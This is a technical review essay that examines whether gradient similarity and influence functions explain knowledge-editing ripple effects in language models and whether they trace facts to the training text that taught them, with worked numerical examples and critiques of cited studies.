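### Two clusters, and two tasks with no correlation

The points in these plots form two clusters, one with low similarity and small gains and one with high similarity and large gains. This makes the correlations harder to interpret, because the gap between the clusters can produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose half the points centre on a GradSim of 0.1 and a gain of 0, and the other half on a GradSim of 0.8 and a gain of 20. If GradSim has a standard deviation of 0.15 within each half, the gain has one of 5, and the two are unrelated there, the overall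 correlation is still 0.82.

A score that only separates two groups can still be useful, but GradSim might be separating easy questions from hard ones. The upper cluster may well be made up of subject aliasing questions. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" name the same person, and the rest of the prompt and the answer are the same, so we would expect both a high GradSim and a successful ripple. Correlations within each task would show whether GradSim predicts anything beyond what the question type already does. Comparing GradSim with simple word overlap between the prompts and answers would also help.

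Qin and colleagues found no correlation on the other two tasks, preservation and relation specificity. If gradient similarity measures how strongly two facts are coupled, it should predict damage as well as successful updates, even though the facts in these tasks aren't supposed to change. An edit lowers the probability of the edited fact's old answer. If another fact's old answer has a similar gradient, the edit should tend to lower that answer's probability too, so higher similarity should go with more damage.

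Too few questions might explain the lack of correlation for preservation, which has about one question for every two edits. That is a weaker explanation for relation specificity, which has four to eight questions per edit. Baser and colleagues did find rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 between GradSim and the size of the change in other facts, though their own hidden-state score did better. They counted changes in either direction, which may partly explain the different result.

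The outcome measures also miss many coupled changes. An exact match requires the right new answer, so a model that switches from the old answer to nonsense scores the same as one that doesn't change. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. The model kept its old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% (with text such as "unknown"), and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. So the edit had changed the answer in about four-fifths of the failures, but the exact match rate treats these changes as no ripple.

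### Negation, over-ripple and other languages

Qin and colleagues also studied three ways ripple effects go wrong. In their abstract, they link these failures to "very low GradSim", but only some of the failures have it.

The clearest exception is negation. After an edit that makes the actor Jet Li a citizen of Singapore, the model also completes "Jet Li is not a citizen of" with "Singapore". Across the poster's examples, the rise in the new answer's log-probability after the negated prompt was about 0.8 times the rise after the original prompt, plus 3.6. An edit that raised the log-probability of "Singapore" by 20 for the original prompt would typically raise it by about 19.6 for the negated one. The poster describes GradSim as high between a fact and its negation and attributes this to "shared storage locations".

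High similarity predicts this mistake for the same reason it predicts a successful ripple. Two prompts with nearly the same words and the same target token tend to have similar gradients, so a step that makes "Singapore" more likely after one makes it more likely after the other. The cosine doesn't measure whether the second change is right, which depends on what "not" means.

The ROME result has a simpler explanation that doesn't need gradients. These models process text from left to right, and "not" comes after the token "Li", so their internal state at "Li" is the same for both prompts. ROME makes its edit at that token, so the edited layer outputs the same new vector in both cases. Only later steps could use the negation to produce a different answer. The result is good evidence that the two prompts share the first part of their pathway, but it doesn't show that the model had stored a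 separate negated fact in the same place.

Edited models have similar trouble when the question contains the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) joined each edited prompt to its new answer and asked the model whether the resulting statement was true. Models that reliably produced the new answer did much worse on this test. The edits seem to make particular words more likely without giving the model a fact it can use in other ways.

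In over-ripple, the model answers a related question with the edited fact's new object. After an edit that changes Jet Li's country to Singapore, the model might say that the country's currency is "Singapore" instead of "Singapore Dollar". Qin and colleagues compared the gradient for the edit with the gradients for the wrong and right answers to the related question. The wrong answer had the higher GradSim.

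We would expect this if much of the similarity comes from the error signals, which start out closely aligned whenever two prompts have the same answer. The abstract's description fits here if it refers to the right answer, whose similarity is lower. But someone using GradSim to anticipate the mistake would have to think of the wrong answer first and compute its gradient too.

The cross-lingual results fit the abstract best. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in English, the model mostly kept its old answer in Chinese, and vice versa. GradSim between the two versions clustered near 0, so in this case low similarity did coincide with edits failing to carry over.

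It is unclear why the similarity was low. The model might store the facts separately for each language, but the prompts also have different tokens, the subject's name has a different spelling, and the answers are different words. Each of these differences can reduce the cosine on its own. Facts whose answers are numbers, such as years of birth, would make a useful comparison, because the answer could be the same in both languages.

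### How well the score matches the edit

The first-order argument for gradient similarity concerns a small gradient step. What Qin and colleagues tested differs from that in several ways.

GradSim uses the old answers, but the edit installs a new one, and the outcome is the probability of another new answer. This difference wouldn't matter if each prompt had only two possible answers. Raising the probability of one answer would then lower the probability of the other, so the gradients of their log-probabilities would point in exactly opposite directions. Replacing both old answers with new ones would flip both gradients and leave their cosine unchanged.

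With three possible answers, the choice between old-answer and new-answer gradients can matter a lot. Suppose two prompts produce the same hidden state at the output matrix, and the model gives Paris, the old answer to both, a probability of 0.8 and Rome and Lyon 0.1 each. The old-answer gradients for this matrix have a cosine of 1. If the new answer should be Rome for the first prompt and Lyon for the second, the new-answer gradients have a cosine of only 0.32. The diagram on the paper's poster and the paper's over-ripple analysis both use new-answer gradients. It would be useful to know which version predicts ripple effects better.

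The score also covers far more weights than the edit changes. ROME changes one down-projection, which in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. More than 99% of the entries in each gradient therefore belong to weights that stay fixed. Two facts could have a high GradSim because their gradients are similar elsewhere in the model and still respond differently to a change in this matrix.

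Even within the edited matrix, the ROME update differs from a gradient step. A gradient step on one token changes the layer's output for another in proportion to the dot product of their keys, whereas ROME weights that product by C⁻¹. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so a gradient step on one would strongly affect the layer's output for the other. But if C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a ROME edit to one would leave the output for the other unchanged, because the weighted product is 10×10/100 − 1×1/1 = 0.

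This protection hardly helps, however, when facts share a subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to edit two facts in GPT-J. When the facts had the same subject, the cosine of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit was much less likely to survive than when the subjects differed. Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, language and mother therefore all have nearly the same key at his name. An edit there changes the output for all three, although only some should change.

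Qin and colleagues also pooled successful and failed edits, unlike Cohen and colleagues. If an edit fails to install the new answer, there may be no change to spread to related facts, however similar the gradients are. Including failed edits could weaken the correlation by adding noise, or strengthen it if facts with low GradSim to their neighbours are also harder to edit. The relative gain partly accounts for failed edits, but it is least reliable when an edit has barely worked.

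The correlations are rather high given these mismatches, which is impressive, but the mismatches also make it hard to say what causes the correlations. Qin and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they have shown only a correlation, although on their poster they call GradSim an "explanation for when and why ripple effects happen". To show that shared storage is the cause, they would need to change how much storage two facts share and see whether the ripple effect changes too.

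Editing experiments may be a poor way to find how a model originally stored its facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT work by making the model attend too strongly to the edited content, and that the old fact remains in the model. A mask that switches off a small part of the model was trained on a few edits, and it also restored the original answers for other edited facts. When the mask was active during editing, ROME succeeded less often. If different edits depend on the same mechanism, two facts can change together because of how the editor works, even if the model had stored them separately.

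### A later test on the edited layer

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid one of these problems by computing the gradient cosine only for the weights of the edited layer, though they still use the old answers. They treat the cosine as an "operational proxy" for how far pre-training has tied two facts together.

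Five editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, were tested on GPT-J using facts from RippleEdits. Each edit had one set of related facts that should change and another that should stay the same. On average, the model's answers changed correctly for 62.5% of the first set, but went from right to wrong for 64.7% of the second.

The team then sorted the edits into three equal groups by the average gradient cosine between the edited fact and its neighbours. For most editing methods, groups with a higher cosine had more correct updates. The cosine was less strongly associated with damage. This agrees with Qin and colleagues, who found a correlation for facts that should change but none for facts that should stay the same.

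Key similarity behaved differently. Edits damaged more of the facts that should stay the same when those facts' keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Among facts that should change, correct updates were most common at moderate similarity and sometimes less common at very high similarity. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to neighbours that need different new answers. The ROME formula suggests the same explanation, because the edited matrix must return almost the same vector for two tokens with almost the same key. This helps when the new answers are compatible but otherwise hurts.

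The clearest predictor of damage was how tightly the keys of the unchanged facts clustered. This measure uses neither the gradients nor the edited fact's key, so some neighbourhoods may simply be easier to damage than others.

The study averages over each edit's neighbours before sorting the edits. It therefore shows that edits whose neighbours are more similar on average have larger ripple effects, but not that an edit's most similar neighbour is the most likely to change. Huang and colleagues also describe the patterns as correlational, because they observed naturally occurring neighbourhoods and did not vary the similarity.

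They then designed an editing method that plans the new values for a whole neighbourhood together. One term in the method keeps the planned values close when the keys are close. Removing it lowered LLaMA3's accuracy on logical generalization from 72.1% to 61.2%. This is some evidence that key similarity is useful in practice, though the test removed the whole term and not just its dependence on keys. They left the gradient cosine out of the method because it "depends on the layer, objective, and editor".

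## What do influence functions add by correcting for loss curvature?

Influence functions estimate where training would settle by correcting gradient similarity for loss curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The gradient cosine that Qin and colleagues used, by contrast, treats all weights alike and describes one small step from the current weights. The curvature correction can reverse the sign of a score, and in its exact form it makes the score independent of how the weights are scaled. Influence functions still don't locate a fact in the weights, and for a large model researchers can compute only rough versions of them.

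### From a little extra weight to a formula

Suppose a model's weights minimise J, the average loss over n training examples. Adding ε times one example's loss to J gives that example slightly more weight, which moves the minimum a little. We can derive the resulting change in the loss on a query in four steps.

1. At the old minimum, the gradient of J is zero. At the new one, the gradient of J plus ε times the example's gradient, g_train, is zero.
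2. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of J changes from zero to about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column per weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient's i-th entry changes as weight j moves.
3. So HΔ + ε g_train ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g_train.
4. The query's loss changes by g_query · Δ, or about −ε g_queryᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

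Removing the example altogether means setting ε to −1/n, and the query's loss then rises by about 1/n times

influence score = g_queryᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

A positive score means that the example supported the model's answer.

If H is the identity matrix, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. Gradient similarity is therefore the influence function for a loss that curves equally in every direction.

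To compare two facts, we can treat the first as the training example and the second as the query. Swapping them gives the same score because H is symmetric. If the first fact never appeared in training in that form, the score estimates the effect of adding it with a small weight.

### Why steep directions count for less

For a single weight whose loss curve is a bowl with curvature h, adding an example with gradient g, its loss scaled by a small factor ε, moves the bottom of the bowl by about −εg/h. If h is 10, the minimum moves a tenth as far as it would if h were 1. The minimum moves less in a steep bowl because changing the weight would quickly raise the total loss on the other training examples.

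With two weights, this can change the sign of the score. Let the gradients of two facts be (1, 1) and (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a small step on the first fact should lower the loss on the second. Now suppose the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second:

H = diag(10, 1), so H⁻¹ = diag(0.1, 1)

corrected score = 0.1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.4

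The two facts' gradients have the same sign for the first weight, but the rest of the training data keeps that weight almost fixed. Their gradients have opposite signs for the second weight, which can change much more. If the first fact counts more in the training loss, the loss on the second fact is higher once training converges.

Both predictions are right, but for different amounts of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) derives a formula that connects them. After K steps of size η, a direction with curvature σ counts with the factor

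(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

When ηK is small, this is about ηK in every direction, which gives gradient similarity. When ηK is large, it approaches 1/σ, which gives the influence function. In the two-weight example, the score is positive for small ηK, crosses zero at about ηK = 0.18, and is −0.22 at ηK = 1.

In a language model, the steep directions are likely to be ones that many texts depend on, such as those for common grammar. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that "broadly perturb the model". For example, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" share most of their words. Raw gradient similarity counts the full effect of this shared wording, while a corrected score should discount much of it.

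### Same model, different cosine

A model's weights also have no natural scale. Each attention head has a value matrix, which extracts information from a token, and an output matrix, which writes that information into another token's hidden state. If we multiply the value matrix by c and divide the output matrix by c, the changes cancel and the model gives exactly the same answers. But the value matrix's gradient shrinks by a factor of c, because the same small change to its enlarged weights now has less effect, and the output matrix's gradient grows by a factor of c.

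Suppose two facts have gradients of length 1 at each of these matrices, with a cosine of 0.8 at the value matrix and 0 at the output matrix. Their cosine over both matrices is 0.4. Setting c to 2 makes the output matrix's gradients dominate, and the cosine falls to 0.05. Setting c to 0.5 raises it to 0.75. The model behaves the same in all three cases, so the similarity of two facts' gradients depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to scale the weights.

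Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how such rescalings affect gradient sizes, which people use to decide which attention heads matter. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was only one in three. These rescalings were deliberate, and ordinary models are less lopsided. In eight publicly available models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Factors in that range would still change the cosine in the example noticeably, moving it between about 0.34 and 0.54. Some common methods for compressing models also routinely rescale paired weights.

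The exact influence score doesn't have this problem. In the two-weight example, replace the first weight with one ten times as large, and have the model divide by ten to compensate. The gradients become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −0.5). Their dot product drops from 0.5 to −0.49, and their cosine from 0.32 to −0.96. The curvature along the new weight is 0.1 instead of 10, so the corrected score is

(0.1 × 0.1)/0.1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.4

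as before. The same holds for any invertible linear change of the weights, θ′ = Aθ. Each gradient g becomes A⁻ᵀg and H⁻¹ becomes AH⁻¹Aᵀ, so every A in the score meets its own inverse.

In the attention example, changing c never changes the loss, so H has no inverse at a minimum. But no example's gradient has a component in the direction that changes c. We can therefore invert H over the remaining directions, and the score is still independent of c.

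In practice, people add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of H before inverting it, which is called damping. This avoids dividing by zero or by tiny numbers, but *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (2013) points out that it formally breaks the invariance. When λ = 1, the two-weight example scores −0.16 with the original weights and −0.24 with the rescaled ones. Strong damping also undoes the curvature correction. When λ = 10, the original weights score +0.005, which has the same sign as the plain dot product.

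### Making the Hessian small enough to use

The Hessian of GPT-2 XL would have over 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, one for each pair of weights, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) separates the usual shortcut into a series of approximations.

The Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the Hessian by keeping only one of its two parts, the one that comes from how the loss curves as the model's outputs change. It drops the part that comes from how the outputs curve as the weights change. The dropped part is multiplied by the model's errors, so it becomes negligible if the model predicts every training example almost perfectly. For the usual language-model loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature, which makes it much safer to invert.

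The next step is a **block-diagonal** approximation, which keeps the curvature within each layer and sets the curvature between layers to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. This ignores how a change in one layer can offset or amplify a change in another, which may matter for facts whose recall depends on several layers.

**K-FAC.** One layer's block is still too big. A down-projection in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 inputs and 1,600 outputs, or about 10 million weights, so its block has about 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the fact that a single token's gradient is the outer product of an error signal δ and an input a. It stores only the average of aaᵀ, called A, and the average of δδᵀ, called S. For the down-projection, these have about 41 million and 2.6 million entries. K-FAC then treats inputs and error signals as statistically independent.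 For one token per fact, the corrected similarity becomes

(aᵀ A⁻¹ a′)(δᵀ S⁻¹ δ′)

The uncorrected version was (a·a′)(δ·δ′), so K-FAC corrects each factor separately. The corrected first factor has the same form as the term in ROME's formula that determines how far an edit spreads to another fact, because ROME's matrix C is also an average of outer products of inputs. In the earlier example of two keys with a cosine of 0.98, that term was zero. A K-FAC score might therefore predict ROME's ripple effects better than the raw cosine does, at least when computed for the edited layer alone.

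**EK-FAC.** K-FAC's two matrices define a set of directions and an estimated curvature, or eigenvalue, for each one. K-FAC calculates the eigenvalue by multiplying the average squared input by the average squared error signal, which is wrong when the two are correlated. Suppose that along some direction the squared input is 4 for half the examples and 0 for the rest, and the same is true of the squared error signal. K-FAC estimates a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. If both are large on the same examples, the true value is 8, and if they are never large together, it is 0. EK-FAC replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along that direction, which takes another pass through the data. It keeps K-FAC's directions, so it can't fix errors in them.

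*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies a different method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, and then corrects for curvature using the second-moment matrix of the compressed gradients, which is their average outer product. These gradients come from the tokens that actually appear in the text, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix for this loss averages over tokens drawn from the model's predictions. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, TrackStar's matrix therefore only loosely approximates the true curvature.

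Chang and colleagues also found that the texts with the highest scores often just resembled the question's template. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the questions' gradients, to reduce the weight of about 1,000 components common to the questions. This is useful for finding relevant text, but it makes a TrackStar score for two facts depend on the other questions in the set as well as on the training loss.

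### Do better approximations give better scores?

Hong and colleagues tested this on Digits, a set of 1,797 images of handwritten numerals, each 8 pixels square. They trained small fully connected networks with one to eight layers, and computed influence scores with the exact Hessian and with each approximation up to K-FAC. To check the scores, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half for each setting. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on each half.

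Better approximations of the curvature generally gave better predictions. The exact Hessian and Gauss-Newton did best, followed by block-diagonal, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The gaps narrowed as training went on and were larger in deeper networks, where interactions between layers were stronger.

The table shows each approximation's share of the total error and loss in going from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, in eight-layer networks. "Error" is how far the approximate inverse is from undoing the true Hessian, and "loss" is the fall in the rank correlation.

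| Approximation | 10 epochs: error / loss | 100 epochs: error / loss | 1,000 epochs: error / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Block-diagonal | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| EK-FAC's directions | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error in the Hessian, and most of the accuracy lost in the influence scores, to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Their tables support the first claim better than the second. The eigenvalues were the largest source of error in six of the eight settings, but the largest source of lost accuracy in only two, and they never accounted for more than 46% of that loss. After 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton step added very little error but caused most of the lost accuracy. The size of an error in the Hessian is therefore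 a poor guide to how much it will reduce the accuracy of the influence scores.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models. The networks were tiny and had no attention, and the team used a single cut-off to discard directions with very low curvature instead of using damping. Large-scale work usually uses damping, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) does.

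K-FAC's eigenvalue errors made little difference in one small language-model test. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with EK-FAC on a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, using 16 pairs of sentences for each of several points of grammar. The two methods ranked the training sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. In their main experiments, K-FAC was the most consistent of three methods at finding training text with the property they wanted.

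### What do the estimates measure?

Even with an exact Hessian, the meaning of the score would be unclear, because the derivation makes assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of J is zero, but developers usually stop training a language model before then. It also assumes that H has an inverse, but large networks have many flat directions, so a slightly reweighted loss has many equally good minima and no unique solution for the weights.

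Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined how much these problems matter in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They trained five types of network to classify handwritten digits, removed one training example at a time, and compared the influence function's prediction with the actual change in test loss. When they retrained from scratch, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks. When they instead continued training from the existing weights without the example, the correlations were hardly better, ranging from −0.28 to 0.51.

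They traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from the one near the current weights.
- Damping acts as a penalty for moving far from the current weights.
- If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of extra training.
- The formula is a straight-line approximation to a curved path.
- Software solves for H⁻¹g only approximately.

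The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. In a two-layer transformer trained on English text, stopping training early contributed the most.

Bae and colleagues argue that these three are differences in what is being estimated, not errors in the estimate. They define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the weights would change if the loss on one example counted for less, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving far from the current weights. For the same five types of network, influence function estimates correlated with the resulting change in test loss at 0.81 to 0.99. The rank correlations varied more, and fell to 0.52 for one network.

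This target resembles knowledge editing more than retraining. An editor such as ROME is also meant to change one answer while leaving the others alone. So a corrected score between two facts might reasonably estimate a ripple effect if the edit is small. It is much weaker evidence about how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on one of the facts.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason for the poor match with retraining, which is compatible with the first. Two training runs on identical data give different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the result much less than this randomness does. An influence function can therefore predict the average change over many runs even if it looks useless when compared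 with a single retrained model.

They also prove a version of the influence formula that doesn't need a bowl-shaped loss. They track how the weights' sensitivity to one example changes during gradient descent with shrinking steps. If the weights settle at a local minimum, that sensitivity approaches the value given by the influence function, apart from a component in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. In a test on a small regression problem, the correlation between the sensitivity and the influence function's value rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat component hardly affected the predictions. This result gives influence functions a stronger theoretical basis, although it still assumes that training runs long enough for the weights to settle.

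Researchers often reduce the noise by averaging scores over models trained with different random seeds, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes. Averaging makes sense for studying training data but less sense for studying storage, because two runs might store the same pair of facts in different ways, and the average would then describe neither model.

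### Effects of training and places in the weights

The three-weight model from earlier shows why no curvature correction can make a gradient score measure shared weights. Its outputs for two facts are u + 3w and v + 3w. One version of the model stores the facts separately in u and v. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the other version, in which both facts depend mainly on w.

The gradients of the two outputs are the same in both versions. If the training loss is half the average squared error on these two facts, the Hessian is also the same. Any score computed from the gradients and the Hessian is then the same too, even though only one version shares its storage.

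The score depends on the damping. The cosine is 0.9 uncorrected, 0.46 corrected with λ = 1, and 0 corrected with no damping, if we leave out the one direction in which the loss is flat. The zero is an accurate prediction about training. Both facts are in the training data and the model can fit them both, so emphasizing one in training doesn't change the model's answer to the other. But in the second version, both facts still depend mainly on the same weight. The corrected score estimates how further training would change the answers, not where the model stores the facts.

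## Do gradient scores find the text that taught a fact, or text that merely looks like it?

Gradient scores find both kinds of text. When researchers rank training sentences by how well their gradients match a fact's, some of the top results state the fact, but more mention only one of its entities. In a controlled test on Wikipedia, 19% of the top-ranked sentences named both entities and 66% named only one. A high score can therefore come from a shared name, answer or wording, which is just as much a problem when comparing two facts.

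Tracing facts to training text is a useful test of gradient similarity because we know part of the right answer. For "The capital of France is Paris", anyone with the training text can search it for sentences that name both Paris and France. If the fact's gradient reflects what the model has stored about it, those sentences should be among the best matches. They are only part of the answer because a model may also learn a fact from text that never states it. We can't check a claim about shared storage against a known answer, because nobody has a list of the weights that hold each fact.

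### Deleting a fact's sentences and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues first checked which text had taught the facts, then tested the scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on two collections of English text, 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus (public-domain and openly licensed documents) and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 multiple-choice items about relations such as birthplaces and capitals, with an average of about 32 possible answers per item. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the fact.

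Many of these facts hardly appear in the training text, so the team kept only those whose two entities occur together in at least ten sentences. For each remaining fact that the model knew, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities, including by aliases. They also deleted sentences that named just one, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much. They removed 0.6% of the Common Corpus sentences and 1.2% of the Wikipedia sentences, then trained a second model on the rest from the same starting weights.

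| Outcome | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full model knew the fact | 52 | 261 |
| Both models knew it | 61 | 398 |
| Only the filtered model knew it | 30 | 158 |
| Neither knew it | 458 | 2,404 |
| Total | 601 | 3,221 |

The full models' knowledge mostly survived the deletions, with 54% of known facts remaining on Common Corpus and 60% on Wikipedia. Only the 52 and 261 facts in the first row clearly depended on the removed text, and even those counts are probably too high. The filtered models also gained 30 and 158 facts, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to reduced competition between answers. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can let "Prague" become the top answer for the Czech Republic. But chance may also have contributed, since each model was trained only once and the full and filtered models saw their text in different orders. Chance alone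 should produce about as many losses as gains, and losses exceeded gains by only 22 and 103 facts. Training a second full model on the same text in a new order would show how many facts change without any deletions.

Some facts may have survived because the filter missed unusual forms of a name, and others because the model could guess them. A model that always ranks "English" first when asked about someone's native language will be right about every English speaker, in all three wordings. It could also guess from related facts or from the sentences about common entities that the team left in. So for many facts there may be no small set of sentences that taught them. At least in models of this size, what looks like knowledge of one fact can come from the combined effect of a lot of text about other things.

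### What the scores found

The team compared three gradient scores on the facts that had depended on the removed text. The first is the uncorrected gradient score, which they call GradSim, though Qin and colleagues use that name for a different score. The other two, TrackStar and K-FAC, correct for loss curvature in different ways.

They also included BM25, a standard search formula that compares words and doesn't use the model. A text's score rises with each query word it contains. Rare words add more, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in long texts count less. In a corpus of a million sentences, a word found in 100 of them counts about 13 times as much as a word found in half of them.

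To save computing time, the team searched a random sample of five million sentences, plus every sentence deleted for the fact being tested. This made the task easier, because the search included every target sentence but only about one in 29 of the other sentences in Common Corpus, or one in 39 in Wikipedia.

Each sentence got two gradient scores, one against the fact with its right answer, such as "Paris is in France", and one against the same fact with a wrong answer, such as "Paris is in Germany". The sentences were then ranked by the difference between the two scores. A sentence that shares only the words "Paris is in" with the fact should score about the same both times, so the subtraction mostly cancels its score.

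Even so, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities on Common Corpus, and at most 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC came close, and the uncorrected score was the weakest. The scores did better on some points of grammar, where the target was any sentence containing a particular construction. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the construction, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

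| Construction | Uncorrected | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Not … anymore", "not … ever" | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

Sindlinger and colleagues describe the uncorrected score as consistently the weakest, but it easily beat TrackStar on questions like "Which girls ran?". BM25 found the last construction perfectly, because doing so only requires matching a word such as "himself".

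BM25 did worse than the gradient scores on facts, but the ranking method put it at a disadvantage. The two versions of a fact differ only in the answer, so subtracting their BM25 scores cancels every word except "France" or "Germany". Any sentence about France scores about as well as one about France and Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the team ranked sentences using only the version with the right answer.

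The 66% and 19% figures come from a closer look at the top ten sentences that K-FAC found on Wikipedia. Some of the other sentences used the relation's wording, such as "capital of", with a different answer, such as Germany, or with neither entity. About 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length.

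Sentences that name only one entity can fill most of the top ten even if the scores don't favor them, because they are far more common. Suppose the sample has 100 sentences that name both entities and 10,000 that name only one. If 19% of the top ten name both and 66% name one, a sentence that names both is about 29 times as likely to reach the top ten as a sentence that names one. Precision was also generally higher for facts that had depended on the removed text than for facts the model had not learned. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something the model learned, though a high-ranking sentence will usually name only one of the fact's two entities.

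### Earlier contests with word matching

BM25 had already beaten gradient scores in the first benchmark for this task. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a model with 580 million weights, on sentences from Wikipedia summaries. They picked facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and tested whether gradient scores from TracIn could find the sentences that stated them.

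Searching all the training text would have taken too long, so the team had each method rank a short list of sentences for each fact. The list had every sentence that stated the fact, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across facts of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. A method that always ranked the first correct sentence second would score 0.5. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn scored 0.49 with gradients from fine-tuning and 0.62 with gradients from pretraining.

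The second TracIn result fits poorly with the view that gradients show where a model stores a fact. The pretraining gradients, taken before the model could answer these questions, led to the right sentences more often than the fine-tuning gradients did. They probably reflected resemblances between the texts, since the model had stored little knowledge of the facts. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that saturation affected the fine-tuning gradients, meaning that they shrank on facts the model already knew well.

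Gradients did better when the team made word matching harder. They invented 5,000 entities, gave each one four names (such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity"), and worded the relations in two ways. On these facts TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Nearly all of TracIn's top ten sentences stated the fact, compared with about half of BM25's. So gradients can connect different wordings of the same fact, at least when the model has just learned it and has no other source for it. (These are best-case figures, because the team chose the layers that worked best.)

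In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) reused the real facts with a larger pool of 10,000 sentences. On 100 questions, TracIn's first result was correct 19% of the time and BM25's 83%. Rewording the questions cut BM25's figure to 62%, which shows how much it depends on matching words, but it was still far ahead of TracIn.

Their analysis of TracIn's failures found that gradient similarity was meaningful only when the question and the training example had the same form. mT5 learns by filling in blanks. A sentence with "Maryland" blanked out trains it to predict "Maryland", and the same sentence with "Comptroller" blanked out trains it to predict "Comptroller", so the two gradients can be quite different. Different sentences can also have similar gradients if the missing word is the same. For the question of where "Comptroller of Maryland" is a legal term, TracIn ranked a sentence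 about an election for that office first and a list of states where something is found, with "Maryland" blanked out, second.

GPT-type models predict every token in turn, so the gradient of a passage adds up the gradients for all of its tokens, and perhaps only one of those relates to the fact. Word order also matters. "Paris is the capital of France" trains such a model to predict "France" after "Paris", but the prompt "The capital of France is" requires it to predict "Paris" after "France".

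A short list of candidate sentences also makes the task look easier than it is. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older gradient method, and its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when each question came with 300 wrong sentences. It fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences in their collection.

### Can text teach a fact without stating it?

Defenders of gradient scores can reply that checking whether the retrieved text states the fact is the wrong test. An influence score is meant to find text that affects the model's answer, even if that text doesn't state the fact. If so, a sentence about Paris that never mentions France might be a correct result.

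Chang and colleagues provide the best support for this reply. They searched the same 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with TrackStar and BM25 for 5,415 facts. They then trained the final 8-billion-parameter model for one step on a single retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 against TrackStar's 0.365. But training on TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for BM25's sentences and 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

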